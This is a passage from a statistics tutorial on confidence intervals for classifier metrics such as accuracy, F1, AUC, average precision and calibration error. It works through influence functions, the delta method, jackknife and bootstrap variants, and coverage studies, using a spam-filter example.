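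The simplest example is an average. If the average score is μ and case z has score s, shifting weight t to z changes the average to (1 − t)μ + ts. The derivative with respect to t is s − μ, so the influence of a case is its score minus the average. If we use the filter's accuracy of 0.9 in place of the unknown μ, a correctly labelled message has influence 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and a mislabelled one has influence 0 − 0.9 = −0.9.

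*von Mises Calculus For Statistical Functionals* (Fernholz, 1983) traces the idea of differentiating a statistic with respect to a distribution to *On the Asymptotic Distribution of Differentiable Statistical Functions* (von Mises, 1947). *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) described the influence function as "essentially the first derivative of an estimator" and used it to study robustness, which is how well an estimate withstands a few bad data points. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the usual rule that a bounded influence function suggests robustness to small contamination, while an unbounded one reveals sensitivity to extreme observations. Accuracy is robust because no message can have an influence outside the range from −1 to 1. The average squared error of a house-price model is not, because one wildly wrong prediction can dominate it.

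### From influence values to a variance

A derivative gives a straight-line approximation to a function. Here the approximation is for the change in the metric when the sample P̂ replaces the population P. Since P̂ is an average of n point masses, one on each test case, a linear approximation to T(P̂) − T(P) is an average of n influence values. Writing Zᵢ for the i-th test case,

θ̂ = θ + (1/n) Σ φ(Zᵢ) + R,

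where R is whatever the straight line misses. The estimate is asymptotically linear if R vanishes faster than 1/√n. According to LeDell, Petersen and van der Laan (2015), in *Computationally efficient confidence intervals for cross-validated area under the ROC curve estimates*, proving this is the main task in constructing an interval from influence values.

For smooth metrics, R usually shrinks like 1/n. *Smoothing Effects of Bagging* (2016) gives the next term of the expansion, which is quadratic in the difference between the two distributions. That difference is of order 1/√n, so this term is of order 1/n.

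The probability that the filter labels two independent messages correctly is a simple example. It equals p², where p is the accuracy, and the expansion is exact:

p̂² = p² + 2p(p̂ − p) + (p̂ − p)².

The middle term is the average of the influence values, and the last term is the remainder. With p = 0.9 and n = 200, the middle term has a standard deviation of 0.038, while the remainder averages only 0.00045.

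If the remainder is negligible, the variance follows in three steps:

1. The influence values average zero over the population, because moving weight from P to a mixture identical to P changes nothing.
2. The test cases are independent, so the variance of the average is the mean squared influence divided by n.
3. The central limit theorem makes the average approximately normal, which justifies the multiplier 1.96.

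The population's influence values are unknown, so the tester computes them from the sample instead. This gives

SE = √(Σ φ̂(Zᵢ)² / n²),

where φ̂ is the influence function evaluated at P̂. For accuracy, the sum is 180 × 0.1² + 20 × 0.9² = 18. Dividing by 200² and taking the square root gives 0.0212, the same as the textbook formula.

### Ratios and F1

Precision, recall and F1 are ratios of two averages. Let a and b be a case's contributions to the numerator and denominator, A and B their averages, and r = A/B the metric. Moving weight to the case changes the numerator at the rate a − A and the denominator at the rate b − B. By the quotient rule, the ratio changes at the rate

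φ = ((a − A)B − A(b − B)) / B² = (a − rb)/B.

For recall, b is 1 for a spam message and 0 otherwise, and a is 1 for a spam message that the filter flags and 0 otherwise. The filter's recall is r = 0.8 and 20% of messages are spam, so B = 0.2. A true positive has influence (1 − 0.8)/0.2 = 1, a false negative has influence (0 − 0.8)/0.2 = −4, and a legitimate message has influence 0. The standard error is √((32 × 1² + 8 × 4²)/200²) = 0.0632. This equals the textbook standard error for a proportion of 0.8 among 40 cases, even though the calculation uses all 200 messages and treats the number of spam messages as random.

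F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). A true positive adds 2 to both the numerator and the denominator, a false positive or false negative adds 1 to the denominator only, and a true negative adds nothing to either. The average denominator is B = 84/200 = 0.42, and r is the F1 of 0.762. The influence values are therefore:

- true positive: (2 − 2 × 0.762)/0.42 = 1.134
- false positive or false negative: (0 − 0.762)/0.42 = −1.814
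- true negative: 0

They average zero over the test set, as they should, because 32 × 1.134 and 20 × 1.814 are equal. The sum of their squares is 32 × 1.134² + 20 × 1.814², or about 107. Dividing by 200² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0517. The 95% interval is

0.762 ± 1.96 × 0.0517, or about 0.661 to 0.863.

The 20 errors contribute 62% of the variance, the 32 true positives contribute 38%, and the 148 true negatives contribute nothing. Adding a thousand legitimate messages that the filter labels correctly would change neither F1 nor its standard error.

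The straight-line approximation is close for one of the resamples in the section on the bootstrap, which had 3 more true positives, 2 fewer false negatives and 2 fewer false positives than the original test set. The influence values give an F1 of 0.762 + (3 × 1.134 + 4 × 1.814)/200 = 0.815, and the actual value was 0.814.

### The delta method

Many textbooks reach the same standard error by the delta method, which starts from a metric written as a smooth function g of a few averages. For F1, these are the four cell proportions of the confusion matrix (the table of true and false positives and negatives). The method uses the derivative of g with respect to each proportion, known together as the gradient, to convert the variances and covariances of the proportions into a variance for the metric:

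variance ≈ (1/n) ∇gᵀ Σ ∇g,

where ∇g is the gradient and Σ is the covariance matrix of the four cell indicators for one case. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, work this out for F1. Writing d for 2TP + FP + FN as a share of all cases, they find that the gradient is 2(1 − F1)/d for true positives, −F1/d for both kinds of error and 0 for true negatives. For the spam filter, these are 1.134, −1.814, −1.814 and 0, which are the influence values.

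In general, a case's influence is the gradient entry for its cell minus the average entry over all cases. For F1 the average is zero, because doubling all four counts leaves the score unchanged. For accuracy, the entry is 1 for a correct case and 0 for a wrong one, and the average is 0.9, so the influences are 0.1 and −0.9. The matrix formula computes the variance of the gradient entries, which equals the mean squared influence.

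For F1, the algebra simplifies to a formula that fits on a pocket calculator:

SE = √(F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1) / (2TP + FP + FN)).

With F1 = 64/84 and a denominator of 84, this gives 0.0517 again. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, start instead from the Jaccard index, which leaves out the true negatives. Here it is 0.615, an ordinary proportion of the remaining 52 messages, with a standard error of 0.0675. F1 rises 0.766 times as fast as the Jaccard index at that point, so its standard error is 0.766 × 0.0675 = 0.0517.

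*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) applies the same method to any metric that is a smooth function of the confusion-matrix proportions. One of its examples is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between predicted and true labels. The MCC formula has a product of four sums under a square root, but a computer can differentiate it easily. The table gives the influence values and standard errors for the spam filter.

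| Metric | Score | True positive | False negative | False positive | True negative | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.900 | 0.100 | −0.900 | −0.900 | 0.100 | 0.0212 |
| Recall | 0.800 | 1.000 | −4.000 | 0 | 0 | 0.0632 |
| Precision | 0.727 | 1.240 | 0 | −3.306 | 0 | 0.0671 |
| F1 | 0.762 | 1.134 | −1.814 | −1.814 | 0 | 0.0517 |
| MCC | 0.700 | 1.125 | −2.561 | −2.270 | 0.079 | 0.0624 |

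Missing a spam message costs the filter slightly more MCC than flagging a legitimate one, whereas F1 penalizes the two errors equally.

Bowyer and colleagues point out that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models omits confidence intervals for metrics that are not simple averages. The delta method can produce intervals for many of these metrics, although Bowyer and colleagues do not trust it on small test sets. Although AUC is not a function of four proportions, it also has an influence function, which is based on how each case's score ranks against the scores of the other class.

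### The jackknife and the infinitesimal jackknife

The jackknife is an older resampling method than the bootstrap. It leaves out one case at a time, recomputes the metric to get θ̂₍ᵢ₎, and measures how much the n results vary:

SE = √(((n − 1)/n) Σ (θ̂₍ᵢ₎ − θ̄)²),

where θ̄ is the average of the leave-one-out scores. For F1 on the spam data, there are only three different results. Leaving out a true positive gives 62/82 = 0.756, leaving out an error gives 64/83 = 0.771, and leaving out a true negative gives 0.762 as before. These scores are much closer together than scores from separate test sets would be, because any two leave-one-out samples share nearly all their cases. The factor (n − 1)/n, applied to a sum instead of an average, makes up for this. The standard error is 0.0524.

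Leaving out a case is the same as shifting weight by t = −1/(n − 1), which reduces the case's probability from 1/n to zero. The jackknife therefore estimates each influence value using a small, finite step, as (n − 1)(θ̂ − θ̂₍ᵢ₎). For the spam filter, this gives 1.156 for a true positive and −1.827 for an error, compared with exact derivatives of 1.134 and −1.814.

The infinitesimal jackknife shrinks the step to zero. Yousef (2019), in *Machine Learning Assessment*, credits it to a 1972 memorandum by Jaeckel, two years before Hampel's paper. *The Infinitesimal Jackknife and Combinations of Models* (2022) defines it by treating the estimate as a function of the n case weights and replacing that function with its tangent plane at the point where every weight is 1/n. The slopes of the plane are the influence values at P̂, and the variance estimate is the sum of their squares divided by n². In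 *Nonparametric Estimates of Standard Error* (1981), Efron showed that the infinitesimal jackknife, the influence-function method and the delta method are identical.

The case weights also connect these methods to the bootstrap. Each bootstrap resample is a set of weights in which a case drawn twice gets 2/n and an omitted case gets 0. The metric can be pictured as a surface over the space of possible weights, and the bootstrap measures how much its height varies over random resamples. The infinitesimal jackknife replaces the surface with its tangent plane. The ordinary jackknife uses a plane through the n leave-one-out points, and *The Jackknife Estimation Method* (2016) states that the jackknife variance estimate is exactly n/(n − 1) times the bootstrap variance for that plane.

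If the metric is an average, the surface is flat and the methods differ only by that factor. For the filter's accuracy, the standard error is 0.0212 from the bootstrap and 0.0213 from the jackknife. The surface for F1 is slightly curved, so its standard errors differ more, at 0.0517 from influence values, 0.0524 from the jackknife and about 0.053 from the bootstrap. With 2,000 messages in the same proportions, the three F1 standard errors would differ by about 0.2%. Statisticians call this agreement to first order.

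*The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance* (2023) notes that in high-dimensional models, which have very many parameters, the infinitesimal jackknife and the bootstrap may not agree even to first order, so they may not converge to the same answer even with unlimited data. F1 depends on only four proportions, few enough to avoid this problem. An F1 averaged over hundreds of categories with a handful of cases each might not avoid it, so computing both is worthwhile in that case.

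Once the influence values are known, computing the standard error takes a single pass through the data. LeDell and colleagues developed their method for cross-validated AUC, where each bootstrap replicate would require retraining the model. The bootstrap is useful mainly because it requires no derivation. It is also fast enough for a frozen model and a few thousand cases, and in that setting the main advantage of influence values is that they show which cases the uncertainty comes from.

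### The multiplier bootstrap

The multiplier bootstrap combines resampling with influence values. It computes the influence values once, and then generates each replicate by giving them random weights:

θ* = θ̂ + (1/n) Σ ξᵢ φ̂(Zᵢ).

The multipliers ξᵢ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, often drawn from a standard normal distribution. The straight-line approximation to an ordinary resample's score has the same form, with wᵢ − 1 in place of ξᵢ, where wᵢ is the number of times case i appears in the resample. Subtracting 1 from each of the Poisson weights that Google uses for large datasets also gives valid multipliers.

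The metric is never recomputed, so a replicate takes only n multiplications and a sum. This saves a lot of time for AUC but none for F1, where drawing four random counts is faster.

A single metric with normal multipliers needs no simulation, because the replicates are exactly normal with a standard deviation of 0.0517 and only reproduce the interval from 0.661 to 0.863. The method is more useful when a tester reports several metrics and wants all their intervals to be right at once. Applying the same multipliers to each metric's influence values preserves the correlations between the metrics. Accuracy and F1, for example, have a correlation of 0.83 across test sets like the filter's. The tester records the larger of their two errors, in standard errors, for each replicate. The 95% quantile of these maxima then replaces 1.96. It is below the 2.24 that two independent metrics would need, because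 accuracy and F1 tend to be too high or too low together.

### Five premises and how each can fail

The argument that θ̂ ± 1.96 SE has about 95% coverage needs five premises:

1. The test cases are independent draws from the target population.
2. The metric is differentiable at that population.
3. The influence values have a finite, nonzero variance.
4. The remainder is small compared with the standard error at the actual test-set size.
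5. The estimated variance is close to the true one, and converges to it as n grows.

The first three premises make the estimate approximately normal in large samples, with a variance equal to the mean squared influence divided by n. The fourth lets the tester apply that result to the data at hand, and the fifth lets the tester use the estimated variance in place of the true one. Hong and colleagues state similar conditions for confusion-matrix metrics. Each premise can fail even in a small example.

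The formula assumes that the test messages are drawn independently. Suppose someone accidentally duplicates every message in the test set, giving 400 rows. F1 is still 0.762, but the formula's standard error falls from 0.0517 to 0.0366, although the tester has learned nothing new. Near-duplicates, such as several messages from one spam campaign, also make the standard error too small, but to a lesser degree. A tester who knows the groups can correct for this by adding up the influence values within each group before squaring, but no variance formula can correct for drawing from the wrong population.

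Influence functions require a differentiable metric, but some benchmarks report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across two or more groups. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 0.9 on each of two groups, with 100 test cases per group. Each group's estimate has a standard error of 0.03, and the lower of the two averages about 0.883, so it is biased downward by more than half a standard error. More data doesn't reduce the bias relative to the standard error, because both shrink at the same rate. The bias arises because a small decline in one group's accuracy lowers the minimum, while a small improvement leaves it unchanged. The metric therefore has no single slope for the influence function to use.

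The approximation requires a little more than a derivative for each case. *Functional Delta Method*, a chapter of van der Vaart's *Asymptotic Statistics*, explains that a derivative along each fixed direction doesn't guarantee a small remainder, because the direction of P̂ − P changes from sample to sample. Hadamard differentiability does guarantee one, because it requires the approximation to hold even while the direction is converging to a limit. For metrics computed from a fixed number of proportions, an ordinary continuous gradient is enough.

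**Finite, nonzero variance.** Suppose a forecasting model's loss exceeds x with probability 1/x^1.5 for every x above 1. The average loss is 3, but the variance is infinite. The sample standard deviation keeps growing as rare, very large losses appear, and the sample average's distribution does not approach a normal distribution at the usual rate.

The variance can also be zero. An example is the squared gap between the share of messages that the filter flags and the share that are spam. If the shares are equal in the population, the squared gap is at its minimum, where its slope is zero, so every influence value is zero. The quadratic term of the expansion then determines how the estimate varies, and the estimate behaves like the square of a normal variable. In large samples, the usual interval contains the true value about 99.99% of the time instead of 95%. *Generalized Prediction-Powered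 Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) excludes such cases by requiring "no first-order degeneracy" in its estimates.

**A negligible remainder.** A test set of 20 messages with 3 true positives, 1 false negative, 1 false positive and 15 true negatives has an F1 of 0.75. The influence values are 1.25 for a true positive and −1.875 for an error. A resample with 6 true positives and no errors has an F1 of exactly 1, but the straight-line approximation gives 0.75 + (3 × 1.25 + 2 × 1.875)/20 = 1.125, an impossible score. The formula gives an interval from 0.41 to 1.09. F1 is as smooth here as with 200 messages, but the proportions in a smaller sample can differ much more from those in the population, and the straight line is inaccurate for such large differences.

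The median loss has an influence function if the losses have a positive density f at the median. According to van der Vaart, adding a case below the median lowers the median at the same rate no matter how far below the case lies, and the standard error for n cases is 1/(2f√n). The empirical distribution has no density, so the tester has to estimate f separately to get a consistent variance estimate.

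The jackknife fails for medians, as does the leave-one-out step of the BCa interval, so it can't be used to avoid this step. With an even number of cases, the jackknife standard error is √(n − 1)/2 times the gap between the two middle values, which depends largely on chance. Even in very large samples, the jackknife standard error is less than half or more than double the true value about 53% of the time. Yousef excludes the median from the statistics that suit the jackknife because the median is not smooth.

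The bootstrap solves only some of these problems. It gives a consistent standard error for the median under mild conditions and never produces an impossible F1 of 1.125. But the ordinary bootstrap also fails with duplicated messages, tied groups and infinite variance.

### Influence on a score and influence on a model

Machine-learning researchers often use the term "influence function" for a different calculation. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Koh and Liang ask which training examples are responsible for a model's prediction. They approximate how the fitted parameters would change if one training example had slightly more weight, then calculate how that change would affect the loss on a particular test case. This could help a developer find a mislabelled training message that makes the filter reject a legitimate invoice.

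The mathematics is closely related, because training by minimizing average loss sets the gradient of that loss to zero, and van der Vaart derives the influence function for any estimate defined by such an equation. The influence function is minus the inverse of a matrix of derivatives, multiplied by the case's gradient. In Koh and Liang's setting, that matrix contains the second derivatives of the training loss, and it takes a lot of computation to handle for a model with millions of parameters. Giordano and colleagues (2018), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, also put the weights on training cases. They use the linear approximation instead of refitting repeatedly, for example to approximate cross-validation, and report that this can be an order of magnitude faster.

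For a confidence interval around a test score, the weights apply to test cases and the model stays the same. Removing a false positive from the test set raises the filter's measured F1 from 0.762 to 0.771, but the filter would still flag that message. Removing a message from the training set could change the filter itself, and therefore the true F1 that the test estimates.

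## AUC and other metrics built on ranks or thresholds

Accuracy and F1 depend on the cut-off above which a filter calls a message spam. Most classifiers output a score, and a team may want to know how well it separates the two classes before choosing a cut-off. AUC measures this using only the ranking of the scores. Its influence function is harder to derive than F1's because every term in AUC compares two cases.

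### AUC as an average over pairs

With half credit for ties, AUC is

A = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀),

where S₁ is the score of a random positive case and S₀ that of a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The plug-in estimate compares every positive in the test set with every negative, counts 1 for a win and ½ for a tie, and averages the results. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) proves that this estimate is unbiased, with or without ties.

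A test set with 40 spam messages and 160 legitimate ones has 6,400 pairs, but they are far from independent. If one spam message gets a very low score, it loses nearly all of its 160 comparisons at once. The variance formula, which goes back to Hanley and McNeil in 1982, allows for this overlap. With n₁ positives, n₀ negatives and no ties, it is

variance = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀).

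Here Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outscore the same negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one positive outscores two random negatives. *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) uses the same formula for AUC within subgroups.

Suppose the filter's scores are normally distributed in each class with the same spread, and its AUC is 0.9. Then Q₁ and Q₂ are both 0.832, and the standard error is 0.027. Treating the 6,400 pairs as independent would give 0.004, about a seventh of the correct value.

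### From pairs to single cases

The influence-function method needs a sum over cases, so the next step is to split each comparison into a part for each case. Let h(x, y) be the result of comparing positive x with negative y. Then

h(x, y) = A + u(x) + v(y) + r(x, y).

The term u(x) is the probability that x outscores a random negative, minus A. The term v(y) is the probability that a random positive outscores y, minus A. The remainder r is whatever depends on the particular combination. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) uses this split, known as the Hoeffding decomposition. Averaging over all pairs gives

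Â = A + average of u + average of v + average of r.

Dropping the last average leaves the Hájek projection, which is a sum of independent contributions from single cases. This remainder is small because two values of r are uncorrelated even when their pairs share a case, so its variance is proportional to 1/(n₁n₀), while the variances of the other two averages are proportional to 1/n₁ and 1/n₀. In the spam example, the remainder accounts for about 1% of the variance of AUC.

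Shifting weight to one case leads to the same result. If a share p of cases are positive, moving a small weight t to a positive case raises its weight among the positives by about t/p. The influence function that LeDell and colleagues derive is

- for a positive case with score s: φ = (share of negatives scoring below s − A) / p
- for a negative case with score s: φ = (share of positives scoring above s − A) / (1 − p)

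These values average zero within each class, not just over the whole test set, so AUC has the same first-order variance whether the team fixed the class counts in advance or left them to chance. Precision does not have this property. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) criticizes earlier AUC formulas for ignoring both the random number of positives and the uncertainty in the model's fitted parameters. For a frozen model, the random number of positives has no first-order effect, and parameter uncertainty does not arise. Parameter uncertainty does arise if the model is refitted, and *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (2026) points out that the expansion for a fixed score is then insufficient.

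The rarer class usually contributes most of the uncertainty. In the spam example, the 40 spam messages contribute about 80% of the variance, so adding a thousand legitimate messages would lower the standard error only from 0.027 to 0.024.

### DeLong's variance, worked by hand

DeLong and colleagues published the most widely used variance estimate for AUC in 1988. According to *A Generalized Empirical Likelihood Approach for Two-Group Comparisons Given a U-Statistic Constraint* (2015), they extended an earlier estimate by Sen to several correlated AUCs, such as those of two models scored on the same cases. For a single AUC, the method first computes, for each case, the share of cases in the opposite class that the model ranks correctly relative to it.

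If three positives have scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four negatives have scores 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are 12 positive-negative pairs. The only misranked pair is 0.4 against 0.7, so AUC is 11/12, or 0.917.

| Case | Score | Share ranked correctly | Influence value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.9 | 4/4 | 0.194 |
| Positive | 0.8 | 4/4 | 0.194 |
| Positive | 0.4 | 3/4 | −0.389 |
| Negative | 0.7 | 2/3 | −0.438 |
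| Negative | 0.3 | 3/3 | 0.146 |
| Negative | 0.2 | 3/3 | 0.146 |
| Negative | 0.1 | 3/3 | 0.146 |

The sample variance of the positives' shares is 0.0208, and dividing by 3 gives 0.0069. The sample variance of the negatives' shares is 0.0278, and dividing by 4 also gives 0.0069. DeLong's variance is the sum, 0.0139, so the standard error is 0.118. The 95% interval is

0.917 ± 1.96 × 0.118, or 0.686 to 1.148.

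The upper limit is impossible, since no model has an AUC above 1.

Squaring and adding the influence values gives a standard error of 0.099, smaller than DeLong's. The two methods use the same shares, but DeLong's sample variances divide by n₁ − 1 and n₀ − 1, while the influence-function formula divides by n₁ and n₀. With 100 cases in each class, the two standard errors differ by only 0.5%.

DeLong's variance is slightly too large on average because it includes the variance of the remainder r twice. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* removes this bias with an estimator that combines the variance of all the pairwise results with the variances of their row and column averages. For the seven cases, an unbiased estimate is 0.0069, exactly half of DeLong's. With a few hundred cases, the correction is negligible.

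LeDell and colleagues report that their R package computes the variance for 100,000 cases in less than half a second. The bootstrap took about ten minutes in timings by André and colleagues, who used a different computer.

### The logit scale

One way to keep the limits between 0 and 1 is to build the interval for the logit of AUC, ln(A/(1 − A)), and convert the limits back. The logit can take any value, so no limit can fall outside the range. Its derivative is 1/(A(1 − A)), and the delta method gives

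SE of logit = SE / (Â(1 − Â)).

For the seven cases, the logit is 2.398 and its standard error is 0.118/0.0764 = 1.543. The limits on the logit scale are −0.626 and 5.422, which convert back to an interval of 0.348 to 0.996.

This interval includes 0.5, the AUC of random guessing, while the untransformed one starts at 0.686. The logit interval is more believable here. Of the 35 ways to place three positives among seven ranks, two give an AUC of 11/12 or better, so random guessing would do this well 5.7% of the time. These seven cases are therefore weak evidence that the model is better than chance.

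The logit also makes the standard error depend less on the true AUC. Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues (2026), in *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional*, use it partly for this reason. They note that the variance of an estimated AUC is largest near 0.5 and shrinks towards zero at either end, and that the logit approximately removes this dependence. For normal scores and equal class sizes, the logit overcorrects somewhat. On the original scale, the standard error at an AUC of 0.9 is about half that at 0.5, but on the logit scale it is about 44% larger.

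The choice of scale matters less with more data. For the 200 messages with an AUC of 0.9, the ordinary interval is 0.848 to 0.952 and the logit interval is 0.835 to 0.941. Neither method gives a usable interval when the model ranks every pair correctly, because DeLong's standard error is then zero and the logit is infinite.

### Medians and other quantiles

Image-segmentation papers often report the median Dice score over a set of scans, because a few failed segmentations can pull down the mean. Other quantiles are useful too, such as the 5th percentile, which shows how bad the worst cases are.

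The median's influence function extends to any quantile. If q is the τ quantile of the per-case scores and f(q) the density there, a case has influence τ/f(q) if its score is above q and (τ − 1)/f(q) if its score is below. The standard error is therefore

SE = √(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f(q).

As with the median, the tester has to estimate the density, which is especially hard in a thin tail.

Counting cases gives a confidence interval for the median without requiring the density. For any continuous distribution of scores, the number of scores at or below the true median follows a binomial distribution with n draws and probability ½. With 101 scans, this number is between 41 and 60 about 95.3% of the time. When it is, the true median lies between the 41st and 61st scores in sorted order, so those two scores form a 95.3% confidence interval.

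The percentile bootstrap gives nearly the same interval. The median of a resample is at or below the k-th sorted score exactly when at least 51 of the 101 draws come from the lowest k scores, so this probability is also binomial. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the resampled medians are the 41st and 61st scores. The percentile interval therefore has good coverage for medians without requiring a density estimate.

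Confidence intervals for extreme quantiles require more data. With 100 scans, the second-lowest and eleventh-lowest scores form a 95.1% interval for the 5th percentile. With 50 scans, there is a 7.7% chance that no score is below the true 5th percentile, so even the lowest score can't serve as a 97.5% lower limit, which requires at least 72 scans. The bootstrap doesn't remove this requirement, because no resample contains a score lower than the lowest observed one.

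### Why BCa fails for the median

The leave-one-out step that BCa uses to estimate the acceleration reveals almost nothing about a median.

With an even number of cases n, removing any case from the lower half makes the upper of the two middle scores the new median, and removing any case from the upper half makes the lower middle score the new median. The n leave-one-out medians therefore take only two values, each n/2 times. Their deviations from the average are equal and opposite, so the cubes in the acceleration formula cancel and the estimate is zero for any data in which the two middle scores differ. If the two middle scores are equal, all the deviations are zero and the formula becomes 0/0.

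With an odd number of cases there are three possible values, because removing the middle case gives a third. The estimated acceleration is still very close to zero, and with 25 cases it can't exceed about 0.003 in size, however skewed the scores are.

André and colleagues found that the coverage of BCa intervals for the median Dice score falls as the test set grows, instead of approaching 95%. The percentile interval has adequate coverage in the same simulations. BCa does even worse for the median of distance metrics such as the Hausdorff distance, which measures the largest gap between a predicted and a true outline. The group's earlier paper, *Some Hidden Traps of Confidence Intervals in Medical Image Segmentation*, calls the behaviour of two common bootstrap methods for medians "catastrophic" on average. The group later identified BCa and the basic interval as the methods that fail.

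The leave-one-out problem explains the Hausdorff result well. On a pixel grid, this distance takes only certain values, such as 1, √2 and √3, so the middle scores are more likely to be equal in a larger test set, and the acceleration is more often undefined. The problem explains the Dice result less well, because Dice scores rarely tie and an acceleration near zero should leave the BCa interval close to the percentile interval. André and colleagues also mention numerical instability when the middle scores are nearly equal, which may account for part of the decline.

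The failure is easy to run into because SciPy's bootstrap function uses BCa by default. Anyone using it to bootstrap a median should select the percentile method instead.

### Average precision

Average precision is a common alternative to AUC when positives are rare. To compute it, the tester sorts the cases by score, finds the precision among all cases ranked at or above each positive, and averages these values over the positives. In the seven-case example, the precisions are 1, 1 and 3/4, so the average precision is 11/12, which happens to equal the AUC.

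However, the two metrics respond differently to new negatives. Adding a negative with a score of 0.05 raises AUC to 14/15 and leaves average precision unchanged. Adding a negative with a score of 0.95 lowers AUC to 11/15, or 0.733. It lowers average precision further, to 0.589, because the new case reduces the precision at every positive below it.

The influence function has a term for each of these effects. Let π(s) be the precision among cases scoring at least s, B(s) the share of cases scoring at least s, and AP the average precision. For a case with label y and score s, ignoring ties,

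φ = (1/p) × [y(π(s) − AP) + E{Y′ (y − π(S′)) / B(S′), counting only S′ ≤ s}].

The first term is the precision at the case's own rank, which counts only if the case is positive. The second is the case's effect on the precision at every positive ranked at or below it. Y′ and S′ are the label and score of a random case. In the example, the positives have influence values of 0.340, 0.340 and −0.243. The negative at 0.7 has −0.438, and the three lowest negatives have 0. The standard error is 0.099, which happens to equal the influence-function standard error for AUC.

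Average precision has a derivative, but dividing by B(S′) makes it very sensitive to examples at the top of the ranking. The influence of a top-ranked negative grows with the logarithm of the test-set size. The variance stays finite, so the normal interval is valid in large samples, but the straight-line approximation can be poor when there are few positives.

The sample estimate of average precision is also biased upwards, because each positive counts towards its own precision. Suppose a class has one positive among ten cases, and the scores carry no information. The population value is 0.1, the share of positives. In the sample, the positive is equally likely to land at each of the ten ranks, so the expected estimate is the mean of 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/10, which is 0.29.

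André and colleagues suspect that this bias contributed to one of their stranger results. For macro-averaged average precision, which is the mean of the per-class scores, percentile and BCa intervals approached 95% coverage particularly slowly. The basic interval did better, which happened in only this one of their 54 coverage graphs. An upward bias would favour the basic interval because the percentile interval includes the bias twice. They add that the bias does not explain why the pattern disappears when the tester pools all the classes. One possible reason is that the bias is largest for classes with few positives, and macro-averaging gives those classes as much weight as any other.

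### Calibration error

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the messages given a 0.7 probability of spam are in fact spam. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures departures from this. The tester sorts the predictions into bins, often ten of them, and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |share of positives in bin b − average prediction in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b.

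The absolute value in ECE causes two problems. It has a corner at zero, so the metric has no single slope there, and it turns random gaps in either direction into positive error. A perfectly calibrated model has a true ECE of zero, the lowest possible value, so any error in its estimate must be upward.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes predictions of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, with 20 test cases in each of these ten bins. With so few cases per bin, the share of positives differs from the prediction by chance. The average ECE over repeated test sets is therefore about 0.07, even though the true value is zero. With 20,000 cases in total instead of 200, it would be about 0.007.

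Neither standard method corrects this. The influence-function formula gives a standard error of about 0.029, so a typical interval is 0.07 ± 0.056, which excludes the true value. The intervals miss the true value in roughly three out of four test sets, whereas 95% intervals should miss it in one out of twenty. The percentile bootstrap is worse because it resamples data in which the bins already have random gaps, and resampling adds more noise to them. The average replicate is about 0.10, and practically no replicate is zero.

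The usual intervals work again when the true gap in every bin is large compared with its sampling error. With 2,000 cases per bin and a true gap of 0.05 in each, every gap is at least 4.5 standard errors from zero, so the signs of the gaps are nearly certain and the ECE behaves like an ordinary average. The intervals are unreliable for a well-calibrated model on a small test set, because the true gaps are small compared with their sampling error.

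Binning also changes the estimand. If some predictions in a bin are too high and others are too low, their errors cancel and the binned ECE understates the true calibration error. Narrower bins reduce this cancellation but contain fewer cases, so the upward bias grows. In the example above, using 20 bins would raise the perfect model's average ECE from about 0.07 to about 0.10.

A tester can check whether an observed ECE is larger than a perfectly calibrated model would produce by chance. The tester keeps the model's predicted probabilities, uses them to generate new labels at random, recomputes the ECE, and repeats this several thousand times. For the 200 cases, about 95% of the simulated values would be below 0.10, so an observed ECE of 0.07 would be unremarkable, while 0.12 would be good evidence of miscalibration. This test does not give a confidence interval for the size of the calibration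 error.

If an ordinary confidence interval is essential, the average squared loss of the predicted probabilities is easier to work with because it is an average over cases. However, it also depends on how well the model separates the classes, so a poor value does not necessarily mean poor calibration.

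## How coverage and interval length are checked

Statisticians test interval methods on populations where they know the true score and can draw as many test sets as they like, because a single test set can't show whether a method has good coverage.

### A coverage study step by step

1. Choose a population with a known true score θ, and a test-set size n.
2. Draw n cases from it at random.
3. Build a 95% interval from those cases with each method under study.
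4. Record each interval's length and whether it contains θ. If it misses, record whether it lies too high or too low.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. The share of intervals that contain θ estimates the coverage, and the mean of the lengths estimates the expected length.
6. Start again with other populations and other values of n.

*Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017), a standard guide, groups the decisions in planning a simulation under the acronym ADEMP: aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures. *Information Set Emulation* (2026), a simulation study with artificial patients, fixes all five before any results are seen. Otherwise a researcher could keep only the scenarios in which a favoured method happens to do well.

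The estimated coverage is a proportion, so if the true coverage is 95%, its standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/R) for R simulated test sets. This is 2.2 percentage points for R = 100, 0.7 for R = 1,000 and 0.2 for R = 10,000. An observed coverage of 94.2% is therefore compatible with 95% after 1,000 test sets, but after 10,000 it is good evidence of a small shortfall. The standard error grows as coverage falls towards 50%, where *Methods for Population Adjustment with Limited Access to Individual Patient Data* (2020) gives a maximum of 1.58 percentage points for 1,000 samples.

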